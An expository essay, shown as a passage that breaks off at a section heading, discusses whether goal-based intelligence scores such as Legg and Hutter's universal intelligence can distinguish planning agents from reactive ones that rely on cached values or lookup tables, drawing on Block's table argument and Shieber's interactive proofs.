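# Measuring intelligence by goals achieved: can tests tell planning from reactive solving?

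## Planning, reacting and acting far-sightedly

A common way to measure intelligence is to give an agent many different tasks and count how often it reaches its goals. Psychologists test animals and people this way, and AI developers do the same with their systems. One formal measure of intelligence is essentially this score averaged over a very wide range of tasks. Critics object that the count leaves out how the agent reached its goals. One agent may have worked out beforehand where each of its options would lead, while another may have reacted to each situation with a well-learned response. If both succeed equally often, they get the same score, but anyone who thinks intelligence involves foresight will want to tell them apart.

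Most of the vocabulary for this question comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies how agents learn from reward. An *agent* is anything that takes in observations and acts, such as a rat, a person, a chess program or a language model that can use a web browser. Its *environment* is whatever it acts on. A *state* is everything about the environment at one moment that affects what can happen next. A *reward* is a number the agent receives after an action, which the task's designer uses to mark what counts as doing well. A *policy* is the rule that gives the agent's next action for each situation or history, however the agent computes it. In a *behavioural test*, the examiner sees only what the agent does and what happens as a result. A *success score* is the share of tasks completed or the reward collected, regardless of how the agent did it.

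The words "however the agent computes it" matter a good deal. Jonsson and Backstrom, in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, study "universal plans", which assign an action to every possible state, and they describe two ways to build one. A designer can fill in a table beforehand, with an entry for each state; for realistic problems the table is enormous, but looking up an entry is quick. Or the designer can run an ordinary planning program afresh in every state, let it find a shortest route to the goal, and output only the first step of that route. Provided that both break ties in the same way, the table and the program have exactly the same policy. (How large such tables have to grow is a matter for proofs that come later.)

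### A maze with two rewards

Suppose an agent stands at the start of a small maze. A reward of 1 is one step to the left. A reward of 10 is three steps to the right, along a corridor and through an open door. Taking the 1 shuts the door for the rest of the run, and an agent that enters the corridor cannot turn back. The agent can therefore collect a total of either 1 or 10. The state is the agent's position and whether the door is open.

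A *short-sighted agent* compares the rewards for the next step. Going left gives a reward of 1 and going right gives none, so the agent goes left and the door shuts. AI papers often call such an agent "myopic" or "greedy".

Another agent has *cached values*. For each place and direction it stores one number, its estimate of the total reward from there on. It doesn't store which place follows which. It learns the numbers by trial and error. Suppose they all begin at 0 and the agent happens to walk down the corridor while exploring. The last step gives a reward of 10, so the agent stores 10 for that step. On the second walk, the middle step gives no reward but leads to a place where the best stored number is 10, so the agent stores 10 for the middle step too. On the third walk, it stores 10 for the first step. (Practical systems usually move each number only part of the way towards its new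 value, so they need more walks.) From then on the agent compares a stored 10 with a stored 1 and turns right. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a review of research on human and animal choice, explain that this works because the prediction at the next step stands in for all the reward still to come. They write that the method replaces computation with memory.

A third agent has a map. It knows that a step left yields a reward of 1 and a shut door, that a step right leads into the corridor, and so on to the end. At the start, it simulates both routes, adds up the rewards and turns right.

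The agent with cached values and the agent with the map both earn 10 on every run. They also take the same steps in the same order, so a complete record of their movements in this maze would not distinguish them, except perhaps by a pause before the first step. Psychologists have run into the same difficulty in experiments. In the final phase of one that Dolan and Dayan describe, "model-free" and "model-based" control would produce the same choices for different reasons. Model-free control relies on values stored from experience, while model-based control computes them from a model of the task.

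### Three properties, five agents

Arguments about planning tend to run together three things that the maze keeps apart.

One is *far-sighted behaviour*: giving up an immediate gain for a larger later one, whatever process produces the choice. Turning right is far-sighted behaviour.

Another is having a *world model*, meaning information that predicts which state will follow from a given state and action. Information about the current state alone is not enough. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as any approximation, with bounded error, to the probability of each next state given the current state and action.

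*Planning* here means choosing an action by working out, at the time of choice, what would follow from each alternative. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that a planning agent must form possible sequences of future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let the result influence how it acts. They do not require a separate component labelled "world model", because an agent might learn to predict consequences without its designers having built one in. They found that their own agent, which played the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, planned without such a component.

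In *background planning*, an agent uses its model to improve its cached values, then only looks them up when it has to act. *A Look at Value-Based Decision-Time vs. Background Planning Methods Across Different Settings* (2022) contrasts this with *decision-time planning*, a computation that outputs one action for the current state. For example, a maze agent could use its world model to evaluate two routes in advance, then choose between them later by comparing their stored values. Its behaviour would be far-sighted, but it would choose without looking ahead at that moment. From here on, "planning" alone means decision-time planning.

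An agent can also consult a model and be short-sighted. It might use its map to see what one step in each direction would bring, find a reward of 1 on the left and nothing on the right, and look no further ahead.

| Agent in the maze | Reward per run | Far-sighted behaviour | World model | Works out consequences when choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stores only what the next step pays | 1 | No | No | No |
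| Simulates one step and ignores the rest | 1 | No | Yes | Next step only |
| Cached values learned from experience | 10 | Yes | No | No |
| Cached values improved by background planning | 10 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Simulates both routes | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The success score tracks the column for far-sighted behaviour and neither of the columns to its right.

### What "reactive" means

Much of the literature uses "reactive" for agents that choose actions without working out the consequences. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) describe a reactive policy as one that maps observations directly to actions, and in their experiments it produces each action from a single pass through a neural network. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) applies the word to language-model agents that map their observation history directly to an action. The word "directly" is essential to both definitions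 because every policy, including a planner's, maps histories to actions. The maze agent with cached values, which takes the 10, is reactive by this standard.

Other writers contrast planning with *short-sightedness*. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that language models that reason step by step often behave like a greedy policy, choosing whichever next action scores best at that moment. Such a model may produce pages of reasoning before it acts, but in their view that reasoning covers only the next step and leaves out what comes after.

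Wang and colleagues had a language model answer questions by moving from fact to fact through a network of linked facts. They set "myopic traps", which are links that look best at first but lead into poor regions of the network. Choosing the best-scoring next link often led into a trap on the first step. So did beam search, which keeps several promising partial routes instead of one. A version that simulated further ahead entered the traps far less often. The methods did equally well after a forced correct first step, and all of them failed after a forced trap step. Since the language model and the scoring signal stayed the same throughout, lookahead must have made the difference here.

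But that inference depends on knowing how each method worked. An examiner who knows only that an agent avoided the traps can't tell whether it planned. The 1 in the maze is such a trap, and the agent with cached values avoids it without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues make a closely related point when they say that reinforcement learning does its planning offline and embeds it in the model's parameters. A trap test can therefore detect short-sightedness but fail to show that an agent isn't planning as it acts.

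Their mathematical results need the same careful reading. One shows that, for any fixed rule that scores actions step by step and prefers one available action to another, an environment can be built in which following the scores earns nothing while the best route earns an arbitrarily large reward. In this argument, the scores are fixed before the environment is built. An agent that has already learned its scores in the test environment can do much better, because its score for turning right includes the 10. That agent is also greedy, since it always takes the action with the highest score, but its scores measure long-run reward.

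An agent can also fall into a trap despite planning. Many agents discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. The 10 in the maze arrives two steps later than the 1 would, so at the start it is worth 10γ². If γ is below about 0.32, this is less than 1, and an agent that plans by simulating both routes perfectly will still take the 1 instead of following the corridor to the 10.

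Some proposals that don't involve traps also infer process from behaviour too readily. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) proposes a test for language-model agents that use software tools. An agent that repeats the same call after an error counts as model-free, and one that identifies the type of error and changes strategy counts as model-based. The test usefully catches agents that ignore feedback. But an agent could also pass by following a stored rule, such as "after a permission error, try the other tool", without simulating anything.

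### Partly stored, partly computed

Real agents rarely sit at either extreme. A chess player cannot follow every line to the end of the game, so she looks a few moves ahead and then judges the resulting position by experience. Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, call this scheme "plan-until-habit". With two simulated steps, the estimate for a route is

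r₁ + γr₂ + γ²V(s),

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards that the agent predicts for those steps, s is the state it expects to reach, and V(s) is the cached value of that state. In the maze, an agent that simulates one step to the right finds no reward there, reads off the cached 10 for the rest of the corridor, and turns right. It has worked out one step and remembered two. Asking whether such an agent "really" planned seems less useful than asking how many steps it had to simulate, given the estimates it already had.

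Stored estimates can guide the search as well as complete it. Sezener and colleagues propose an agent that extends a route only when the expected benefit of a more certain estimate outweighs the extra time. They simulated this on a grid of 49 squares with the goal in one corner. The agent searched almost evenly in all directions when it had no experience, but searched more towards the goal after ten sample walks from each square.

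An agent can also store a whole plan and reuse it. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* distinguishes habits based on cached values from habits in which a planner chooses a ready-made sequence of actions as a single unit. A maze agent with the second kind of habit would use simulation to choose the entire walk to the 10, then carry it out without further planning. *Caching mechanisms for habit formation in Active Inference* uses a theory that treats choosing an action as a form of inference. One of its simulated agents begins to plan but stops when it expects to reach a familiar state for which it has a stored policy with a probability above 0.9. It then adopts that policy and skips the rest of the evaluation.

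An agent can shift from planning to reacting as it learns. Labiosa and Hanna trained a controller to choose at each decision between acting reactively and calling a planner, using disagreement among four copies of the reactive network as a sign that the situation was unfamiliar. In their maze task, it acted reactively in about half of its decisions. In a further experiment on three of their five tasks, they continued training the reactive network to copy the planner's actions, and the controller called the planner less and less until it stopped calling it at all. The reactive network had learned actions that the agent previously needed the planner to compute, but a record of goals reached might not show this change.

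### Why the difference matters

If two agents shared a policy across every possible situation, no behaviour could separate them, and the difference between them would not matter for predicting what they do. But a test samples only a few situations. The two successful maze agents act alike at the start and along the corridor, but they may act differently once the rewards are moved. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* explains that an agent relying on cached values needs little computation but cannot adjust to a change until it has experienced the long-term consequences, whereas an agent with a model needs more computation for each decision but adapts quickly. Experimenters rely on this difference in adaptation when they change a maze after the agent has learned it.

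Labiosa and Hanna's results suggest how large the gap can be. They trained the reactive network on half the tasks and tested it on all of them. In the maze, acting reactively throughout took an average of 56 units of time per run. Always planning at the longest range took about 25, including thinking time, and the mixed controller took 19.

The difference between the agents matters even more when the goal is new. Suppose someone asks both maze agents for a key that lies on the left, beside the 1. If the key is on its map, the simulating agent searches for a route to it and turns left at the first attempt. The other agent's cached values reflect only the old rewards, so it still turns right. If an AI system's high scores rest on stored responses, they are weak evidence of what it could do with a goal that its developers never trained it on, including one they would never have wanted it to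 have. But a system that has a broad world model and can search it may need little more than a new search to pursue such a goal.

The accuracy of its model still limits how well a planner performs. Labiosa and Hanna gave their planner an accurate model, which few agents outside a laboratory can count on having. Learned world models also become less reliable in situations unlike their training data, although Labiosa and Hanna cite earlier work in which these models degraded less than reactive policies did.

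## Scoring intelligence by goals achieved

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed perhaps the most general success score anyone has written down. They surveyed definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed this as an equation, which they called universal intelligence. Researchers still use it, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents it as a formal definition of machine intelligence. Because the equation is explicit, one can check where foresight enters it.

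### How the equation works

An agent and an environment interact in *cycles*. In each cycle, the environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. Nobody tells the agent the rules or the goal, so it has to discover both from the rewards, much as a dog learns a trick from treats.

Legg and Hutter were concerned with foresight from the start, since they wanted a test in which actions have consequences. Some earlier tests asked the machine to continue a sequence of letters, as IQ tests do. In a companion survey, *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), they object that such a test treats the machine as a passive observer, but an agent in the real world must choose actions that may affect its future.

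The *value* of an agent in an environment is the total reward it can expect to collect there, averaged over chance events. To get a single score, Legg and Hutter add up the agent's values in all computable environments, meaning all those whose behaviour a computer program could reproduce. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all count equally. The weight of an environment μ is 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes μ on some chosen computer, the *reference machine*. Each extra bit halves the weight. The score of an agent π is

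Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where V(π, μ) is its value in μ and the sum runs over all the environments.

The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter regard 10 as the intelligent answer, so they want agents that expect simple patterns to do well on average. An environment's weight depends on how simple it is, not how easy it is. A very complicated environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does is very easy, but it still gets a tiny weight.

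### Why there is no fixed discount

Defining value also requires a convention about time. Suppose a cautious agent quickly learns to earn 0.9 in every cycle, while an explorer averages 0.2 for 80 cycles and earns 1 in every cycle after that. The cautious agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 cycles, but the explorer leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000.

Reinforcement learning usually handles such cases with a discount factor γ, like the one in the maze. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 if it is 10 cycles away and about 0.004 if it is 100 cycles away. An agent judged this way has little reason to look more than 1/(1 − γ) = 20 cycles ahead. Legg and Hutter object that for every horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. They say a horizon of 5 is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. Any fixed γ would build a particular horizon into the definition of intelligence.

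They considered a discount under which an agent looks further ahead as it gets older, but chose the simpler option of admitting only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. This keeps every sum finite without a discount. The maze qualifies if we divide its rewards by 10. An environment may give its whole reward on the ten-thousandth cycle, and that reward still counts in full. The definition therefore requires far-sighted behaviour, with no limit on how far ahead, but doesn't specify how the agent produces it.

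### From random moves to AIXI

Nobody can calculate a real agent's score exactly, but Legg and Hutter rank several simple agents by argument. A random agent ranks lowest among those not trying to do badly. It gets some reward in environments where every action is rewarded, but it doesn't exploit even the simplest patterns.

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score. It has a very high value in the chess environment but a low value almost everywhere else. Chess also takes more bits to describe than many simpler games. If the shortest program for chess were 100 bits longer than the one for some trivial game, the same value would count about 10³⁰ times less in chess.

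The next agent is a basic table-builder that records the average reward following each action after each observation. Nine times in ten it takes the action with the best average, and otherwise it acts at random. Legg and Hutter rank it above the random agent and Deep Blue because it can learn simple regularities in many environments.

A higher score doesn't mean more planning. Deep Blue planned, because it searched through possible continuations of a game before it moved. The table-builder looks up a number and ignores everything after the next reward, yet it ranks higher because the score rewards generality, as Legg and Hutter intended.

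If an environment rewards the agent only when its action differs from its previous one, the best policy is to alternate. The basic table-builder can't learn this because its table has no record of past actions. An agent whose table covers the last two cycles learns to alternate, and it can also learn anything the basic one can, so it should score higher.

Legg and Hutter then add an agent that looks two steps ahead. It estimates its next two rewards and usually picks the action with the highest total, assuming it will choose well in the second step. This helps in many environments, but it would not be enough in the maze from the previous section. The reward of 10 is three steps away, so an agent that adds up only two rewards would still take the reward of 1.

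AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible universal intelligence, but no computer can run it. It begins with every computable environment as a hypothesis, weighted by 2^(−K), and revises the weights as observations come in. Before each action, it considers all possible future interactions and how likely they are, then picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

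### The playground slide

A high score does not necessarily mean that an agent plans, even though the agents at the top of this ranking look ahead. Legg and Hutter's example of foresight shows why.

The agent is at the bottom of a playground slide and can rest or climb. Resting in cycle k pays 2^(−k−4). Climbing pays nothing, but in the next cycle the agent slides back down whatever it does, and sliding in cycle k pays 2^(−k). An agent at the bottom in cycle k can expect the following over two cycles:

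- Resting twice pays 2^(−k−4) + 2^(−k−5) = (3/32) × 2^(−k).
- Climbing and then sliding pays 0 + 2^(−k−1) = (1/2) × 2^(−k).

Foresight yields 16/3, or about 5.3, times as much reward. The ratio is the same over a whole run, in which an agent that always rests collects 1/16 and one that climbs at every opportunity collects 1/3. Both table-builders stay at the bottom except when a random move sends them up. The agent that looks two steps ahead climbs because it finds the larger reward that follows the zero.

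If the maze agent with cached values practises on the slide over many runs, its stored values at the bottom settle at about 0.67 for climbing and 0.40 for resting once and then climbing. These values are multiples of 2^(−k), since rewards halve with every cycle. The agent compares the two numbers and climbs. From then on it earns 1/3 per run, as much as a perfect planner, without ever working out that climbing leads to sliding.

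The task doesn't even require cached values. A program that sends "climb" in every cycle and ignores all signals also earns the maximum of 1/3, because every action has the same result at the top. Like the traps in the previous section, the slide exposes short-sighted behaviour but can't tell a stored choice from a computed one.

A defender of the score could answer that the slide is only one environment among infinitely many. The program that always climbs will fail in most others, and an agent with cached values must learn new ones in each environment, losing reward while it does. On the slide this loss is large. An agent that rests for four cycles before it discovers climbing collects less than a quarter of the reward it would have collected by climbing from the start. But a planner also has to find out what climbing does before it can simulate it. If it needs fewer attempts, it will score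 higher, but a better method of learning cached values would also raise the score.

An agent can also approach the top score without planning exhaustively. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent called Self-AIXI. Like AIXI, it keeps a weighted mixture of possible environments, but instead of searching for the best sequence of future actions, it learns to predict its own behaviour. For each available action, it estimates how well things will go if it takes that action now and then behaves as predicted, and it takes the action with the best estimate. That choice is often a small improvement on its habits, and it then learns to predict the improved behaviour.

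Catt and colleagues prove that the expected gap between Self-AIXI's score and the maximum shrinks to zero as its experience grows. The proof assumes a condition on the agent's behaviour that they find plausible but have not proved in general. The score also counts only reward from the agent's current point onward, so it excludes reward lost during earlier learning. In experiments with approximations that a computer can run, the Self-AIXI version did better than the AIXI version in three environments and equally well in two.

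It is not entirely clear whether Self-AIXI, a self-predictive agent, plans. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes Self-AIXI as "entirely replacing planning", yet also suggests that it captures how people plan, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following. The answer depends largely on whether the agent simulates its predicted future when it chooses or looks up estimates it has already learned, but its score would be the same in both cases.

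### Why the inside of the agent doesn't count

Legg and Hutter deliberately don't specify how an agent works internally. Formally, an agent is any rule that gives a probability for each action after each history, so it could be a computer program or a person pressing keys. They want one scale for people, dogs, flies and software, and a requirement about internal design would limit the scale to one kind of system. They disagree with the researcher R. R. Gudwin, who thinks an examiner should study an agent's architecture and algorithms. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up answers in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter reply that they don't care how inefficient an agent is if it can solve a huge range of problems.

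Their argument about "understanding" is better, and it also applies to planning. If understanding has no measurable effect on performance, they see no practical reason to worry about it. If it does have an effect in some well-defined situation, the score already includes that situation, because it includes all of them. By the same reasoning, the sum includes every computable environment in which looking ahead helps.

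The argument correctly shows that planning can raise the score, but it does not show that we can detect planning from the score. Two agents can reach the same total by doing well in different environments. A difference that appears only in complicated environments will hardly change the total, because those environments have such small weights.

Legg and Hutter accept that a sensible choice can fail and a foolish one can succeed. In one of their examples, a questioner offers twenty $10 notes, one at a time. A player who says yes gets the note, and by the thirteenth round any sensible player has noticed this and says yes. But this time the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. A player not intelligent enough to spot the pattern might say no and live. Averaging over many environments corrects for this kind of luck, because a foolish habit that saves a player in one game will lose money in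 most others. It does much less to correct for well-learned responses, which succeed because they suit the environment and will keep succeeding as long as it stays the same.

### Running the test

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a version of the measure that a computer can run. They generate random programs in BF, a tiny programming language, use each one as an environment, and average the rewards that the agent collects. The random generator produces short programs more often than long ones, so they don't need to calculate any weights. Rewards run from −100 to 100. A random bit in each program determines whether their sign is reversed, so an agent that acts at random averages zero.

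They tested a random agent, an agent that tracks only the average reward of each action, three versions of Q-learning, and MC-AIXI. Q-learning is a standard way of learning cached values. MC-AIXI is a rough approximation of AIXI that learns a world model and simulates possible futures before it acts. In episodes of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked in the order listed, from the random agent at the bottom to MC-AIXI at the top. In shorter episodes the others kept their order but MC-AIXI lost its lead, apparently because its world model takes a long time to learn.

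Legg and Veness also varied how many futures MC-AIXI simulated for each decision, and more simulation consistently gave a higher score. This is good evidence that planning can help on such a test, because they changed the amount of planning themselves. Someone who saw only the score could not tell whether an improvement came from more simulation or from better learning.

The practical version drops part of the original treatment of time. Legg and Veness had no way to check whether a random program's total reward would stay below 1, so they used episodes of fixed length and added up the rewards without discounting. An agent therefore gains nothing by looking further ahead than the end of the episode.

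In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave a related test to 20 students and staff from a university department and compared them with Q-learning. Each test had seven exercises, with between three and nine connected cells and 350 moves in all. Two figures, Good and Evil, moved through the cells in repeating patterns and left positive and negative rewards behind. The participants had to work out which figure was which and where to go. The symbols on the screen were neutral, because a symbol such as a skull would have given Evil away.

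On a scale where random play averages 0, people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues thought the test was probably not general enough, and did not conclude that Q-learning is as intelligent as a person. They warned that a test that works for people or for machines separately may not measure both on the same scale. Legg and Veness suspect that the random patterns in these environments suited algorithms better than people.

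The test also seems to have given people few chances to benefit from planning, since a Q-learning agent that heavily discounted future rewards could match them. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tried 400 combinations of settings for the agent and settled on a discount factor of only 0.35, at which a reward two steps away loses about 88% of its value. In the maze, such an agent would value the distant 10 at about 1.2, barely more than the adjacent 1.

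### Objections to the score

Nobody can compute this measure, because no program can find the length of the shortest program for every environment. Legg and Hutter answer this objection by saying that a definition need not be a practical test, and they compare theirs with the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity, although nobody can check for every regularity. If they used a fixed list of checks instead, someone could build a patterned sequence that passes them all.

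The reply protects the definition, but conclusions about real agents have to come from tests on a finite sample of environments. In such a test, the comparison works against Legg and Hutter, because an agent can be built or trained to suit the sample. They recognize this danger and recommend that an examiner who works through environments from the shortest program to the longest reset the agent each time, so that it can't learn the order.

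The choice of reference machine causes a deeper problem. Changing the machine changes the length of a shortest program by at most a constant number of bits, but this length is in an exponent, so a change of 20 bits can multiply a weight by about a million. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much this can distort a discounted version of the score.

For AIXI as defined for one machine, one can construct an environment that gives no further reward if an agent starts with AIXI's first action, and the maximum reward forever if it starts with any other. A contrived set of weights can give this environment almost all the weight, so that AIXI scores close to 0 and any agent that starts differently scores close to 1. Leike and Hutter also prove that for every computable policy, including one that does nothing, some choice of weights brings its score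 arbitrarily close to the top. They conclude that the score is entirely subjective. Whoever chooses the machine therefore also decides how much looking ahead counts toward the score.

Legg and Hutter had expected the choice of machine to matter little if the machine was simple and the agents were capable. Legg and Veness found some support for this when they changed the number of symbols their machine used and swapped the order in which it wrote rewards and observations. The results stayed qualitatively the same, but these were small changes to one machine. Leike and Hutter point out that a rule such as "use a machine that is simple to describe" leaves open which machine to describe it on. Their constructions are extreme, and I would not expect a sensible test designer to choose one by accident, but nobody has found a principled way to choose the right machine.

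François Chollet, an AI researcher, objects to scoring skill at all. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can make a system skilled at almost any task by building in knowledge of it or training on enough examples. A high score may then be due more to the developers' efforts than to the system. Chollet proposes measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Roughly, a system gets more credit the more a task differs from those it has seen, and less credit the more prior knowledge and experience it needed.

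Under universal intelligence, an agent meets each environment without instructions, and Legg and Hutter note that its score reflects how quickly it learns from data. But Chollet's criticism is strongest regarding what the agent knows before the first cycle, because the score isn't adjusted for that knowledge, and Legg and Hutter even suggest letting agents train on sample environments before a test.

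Measuring efficiency would make it harder to succeed with stored responses, since the experience needed to store them would count against the system. But it would not measure planning, because one system might learn excellent cached values from a few examples while another needs much more experience to learn the model it plans with, as MC-AIXI did. Chollet's approach has led to tests such as ARC-AGI-3, which counts the actions an agent takes in unfamiliar games.

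Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six definitions, including maximising reward and learning efficiently, and prefers to start from prediction. Chen defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately combined with the ability to benefit from those predictions. This comes closer to planning, which also needs predictions that influence a choice. But a cached value is also a prediction, of the total reward to come, and an agent that uses it benefits without predicting any of the events that lead to that reward.

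## Whether a table of reactions can imitate a planner

An agent could even do without predictions when it acts, by looking up each action in a table that someone filled in beforehand. If a table can match any planner, then neither a success score nor a complete record of actions can prove that an agent plans. The argument has four premises:

1. In a fully observed decision problem, at least one of the best possible policies needs only the current state.
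2. If there are finitely many states, a table with one entry per state can hold that policy.
3. An agent that looks up its actions in a table does not work out their consequences when it chooses.
4. A behavioural test records only what the agent does and what happens as a result.

So for any planner that acts as well as possible, there could be an agent that never plans but does equally well in every behavioural test.

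The first premise is a standard theorem. A problem is fully observed when the agent can see the whole state. Let V*(s) be the largest total reward that any policy can expect to collect from state s onward. An action in state s is then worth, on average, r + γV*(s′), where r is the next reward, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. Because the state includes everything that affects what can happen next, this number is the same whatever route the agent took to s. An agent that always takes the action with the highest number does as well as any agent can, and it never needs to remember its past. (The theorem has conditions, such as finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1. If the task has a deadline, the time left must count as part of the state.)

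Many agents see only part of the state. A card player, for example, can't see the other hands, so she has to use what happened earlier in the game. A table for her would need an entry for each possible history. It would be far longer, but still finite if the test has a time limit and the player can receive only finitely many different observations. In principle, the table can also handle new goals by having a separate set of entries for each one.

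The third premise follows from the definition of planning. Whoever filled in the table may have planned a great deal, but they did it before the time of choice.

### Block's conversation machine

The best-known version of the argument is about conversation. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) described a machine that would pass an hour-long test just by looking up stored replies.

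Only finitely many strings of sentences are short enough for someone to type in an hour. Block imagines a large team of programmers who go through all of them and keep those in which one side of the conversation is sensible. To make the replies consistent, the programmers might give the answers that Block's Aunt Bertha would have given. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. The judge replies, and the machine looks for strings that begin with all three sentences. A more compact version stores a branching tree, with one reply to each thing the judge might type at each point.

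Block says that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. He also extends the example from talking to acting. Sense organs have limited resolution, so a robot can receive only finitely many sequences of stimuli in a given time, and programmers could in principle list a response to each.

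Another of his examples fits planning even better. Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, playing black against one and white against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. Each grandmaster then faces moves that the other chose by looking far ahead, without Jones looking ahead at all.

A lookup table can also imitate how long a person takes to reply. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that Aunt Bertha, the person being imitated, would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. To reproduce such differences, the table can store a time for each character of a reply along with the character itself.

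### Does the process matter?

Some philosophers reject Block's conclusion because they think only behaviour counts. Block quotes Michael Dummett, who held that a robot that behaved like a speaker of a language would have as good a claim as a human speaker to implicit knowledge of that language, however different its internal mechanism. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a direct reply to Block, also argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour counts, not the nature of its processes. Legg and Hutter took a similar view.

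Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, illustrates the two views of intelligence with a cold and fluency in Italian. A boy can fake a cold by coughing and complaining, because illness needs a hidden cause. But nobody can fake fluency through a perfect hour-long conversation in Italian, because being fluent means speaking that way. People who judge intelligence by behaviour alone think of it as like fluency.

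They may be right about intelligence, but planning is defined by a process, so an agent can show every outward sign of planning without doing it, just as someone can have all the symptoms of a cold without having one. One can accept Dummett's view of language and still ask whether an agent worked out the consequences of its options.

Planners can still work in different ways. Block makes the same point about intelligence by imagining Martians who behave as people do but process information quite differently. He says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. His argument excludes only one kind of process.

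McDermott objects that Block's table seems stupid partly because we imagine people composing its entries. If a program modelled a human mind and another program automatically converted it into a table, the table would be an "optimized" version of the first program. McDermott argues that we should credit the table with whatever mental states we would credit to the original, so we can't simply dismiss the possibility that it is intelligent.

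Applying McDermott's conversion to planning would be like running a chess program on every legal position and saving its moves. The saved table would play exactly as the program does, but all the searching would have taken place before the first game, which makes the table an extreme case of background planning. McDermott's argument may justify calling the table intelligent, but it doesn't show that the table plans when it looks up a move.

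### How large the conversation table would be

The table argument shows that a non-planner could pass. But an examiner usually wants to know how likely it is that the agent she is testing is a non-planner, so the size of the table matters.

Block considers the objection that his machine is impossible because of its size. He starts from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words and assumes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. There would then be 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations of 100 such sentences, far more than the number of particles in the universe. The tree version is smaller because it stores only one reply to each remark, but it still needs about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches if the judge types 50 of the sentences.

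Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is refuting a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. He also suggests that the programmers could shrink it by restricting the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words, or by imitating someone who is bored and barely listens. He admits that such tricks only postpone the combinatorial explosion, because the machine uses memory in place of intelligence.

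One could therefore amend the definition to call an agent intelligent if it can always reply sensibly without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block answers that adding this condition concedes his main point, because the condition concerns what goes on inside the agent. Shieber agrees that the condition is about the agent's internals, but argues that a test can still show whether an agent meets it.

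He borrows the idea of an *interactive proof* from computer science. Suppose Peter claims that two large networks of points and lines are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. Victoria can't feasibly check this herself, so she secretly picks one of the networks, shuffles its labels and asks Peter which one it was. If the networks differ, Peter can always work out the answer, given enough computing power. If they are the same, he can only guess, and his chance of guessing correctly k times in a row is 1 in 2ᵏ. By repeating the test, Victoria can make the chance of error as small as she likes, although she never gets a proof in the ordinary sense.

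Shieber treats conversation similarly. An agent counts as having a general ability to converse if it would respond sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of remarks. The judge draws k sequences at random and passes the agent if it handles at least 75% of them. The chance of passing an agent that lacks the ability is then below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 sequences and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. So a sample of behaviour can support a conclusion about how the agent would have responded to remarks the judge never made.

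Each extra bit of conversation doubles the number of possible sequences a table must cover. Storing replies to only half of them lets the table handle just one more bit. Shieber generously estimates that the observable universe could store at most 10²⁰⁰ bits. A table that size would run out after about log₂ 10²⁰⁰ bits of conversation, which he rounds to 670. English carries roughly one bit per character, so 670 bits is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, a conversation of 800 words would exhaust the table.

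The argument depends on how the judge chooses her remarks. If she keeps to topics that the programmers prepared for, a good transcript proves very little. Shieber compares this to a rigged demonstration, and notes that an onlooker can't tell from the transcript whether she kept to those topics.

Shieber's result also rules out only memorisation. He doesn't claim it shows that an agent that passes must be intelligent, and it doesn't show that the agent plans. Compact rules may respond well without listing every case, as a table does, or simulating options, as a planner does. Researchers in AI planning argued about this possibility in the late 1980s.

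### The dispute over universal plans

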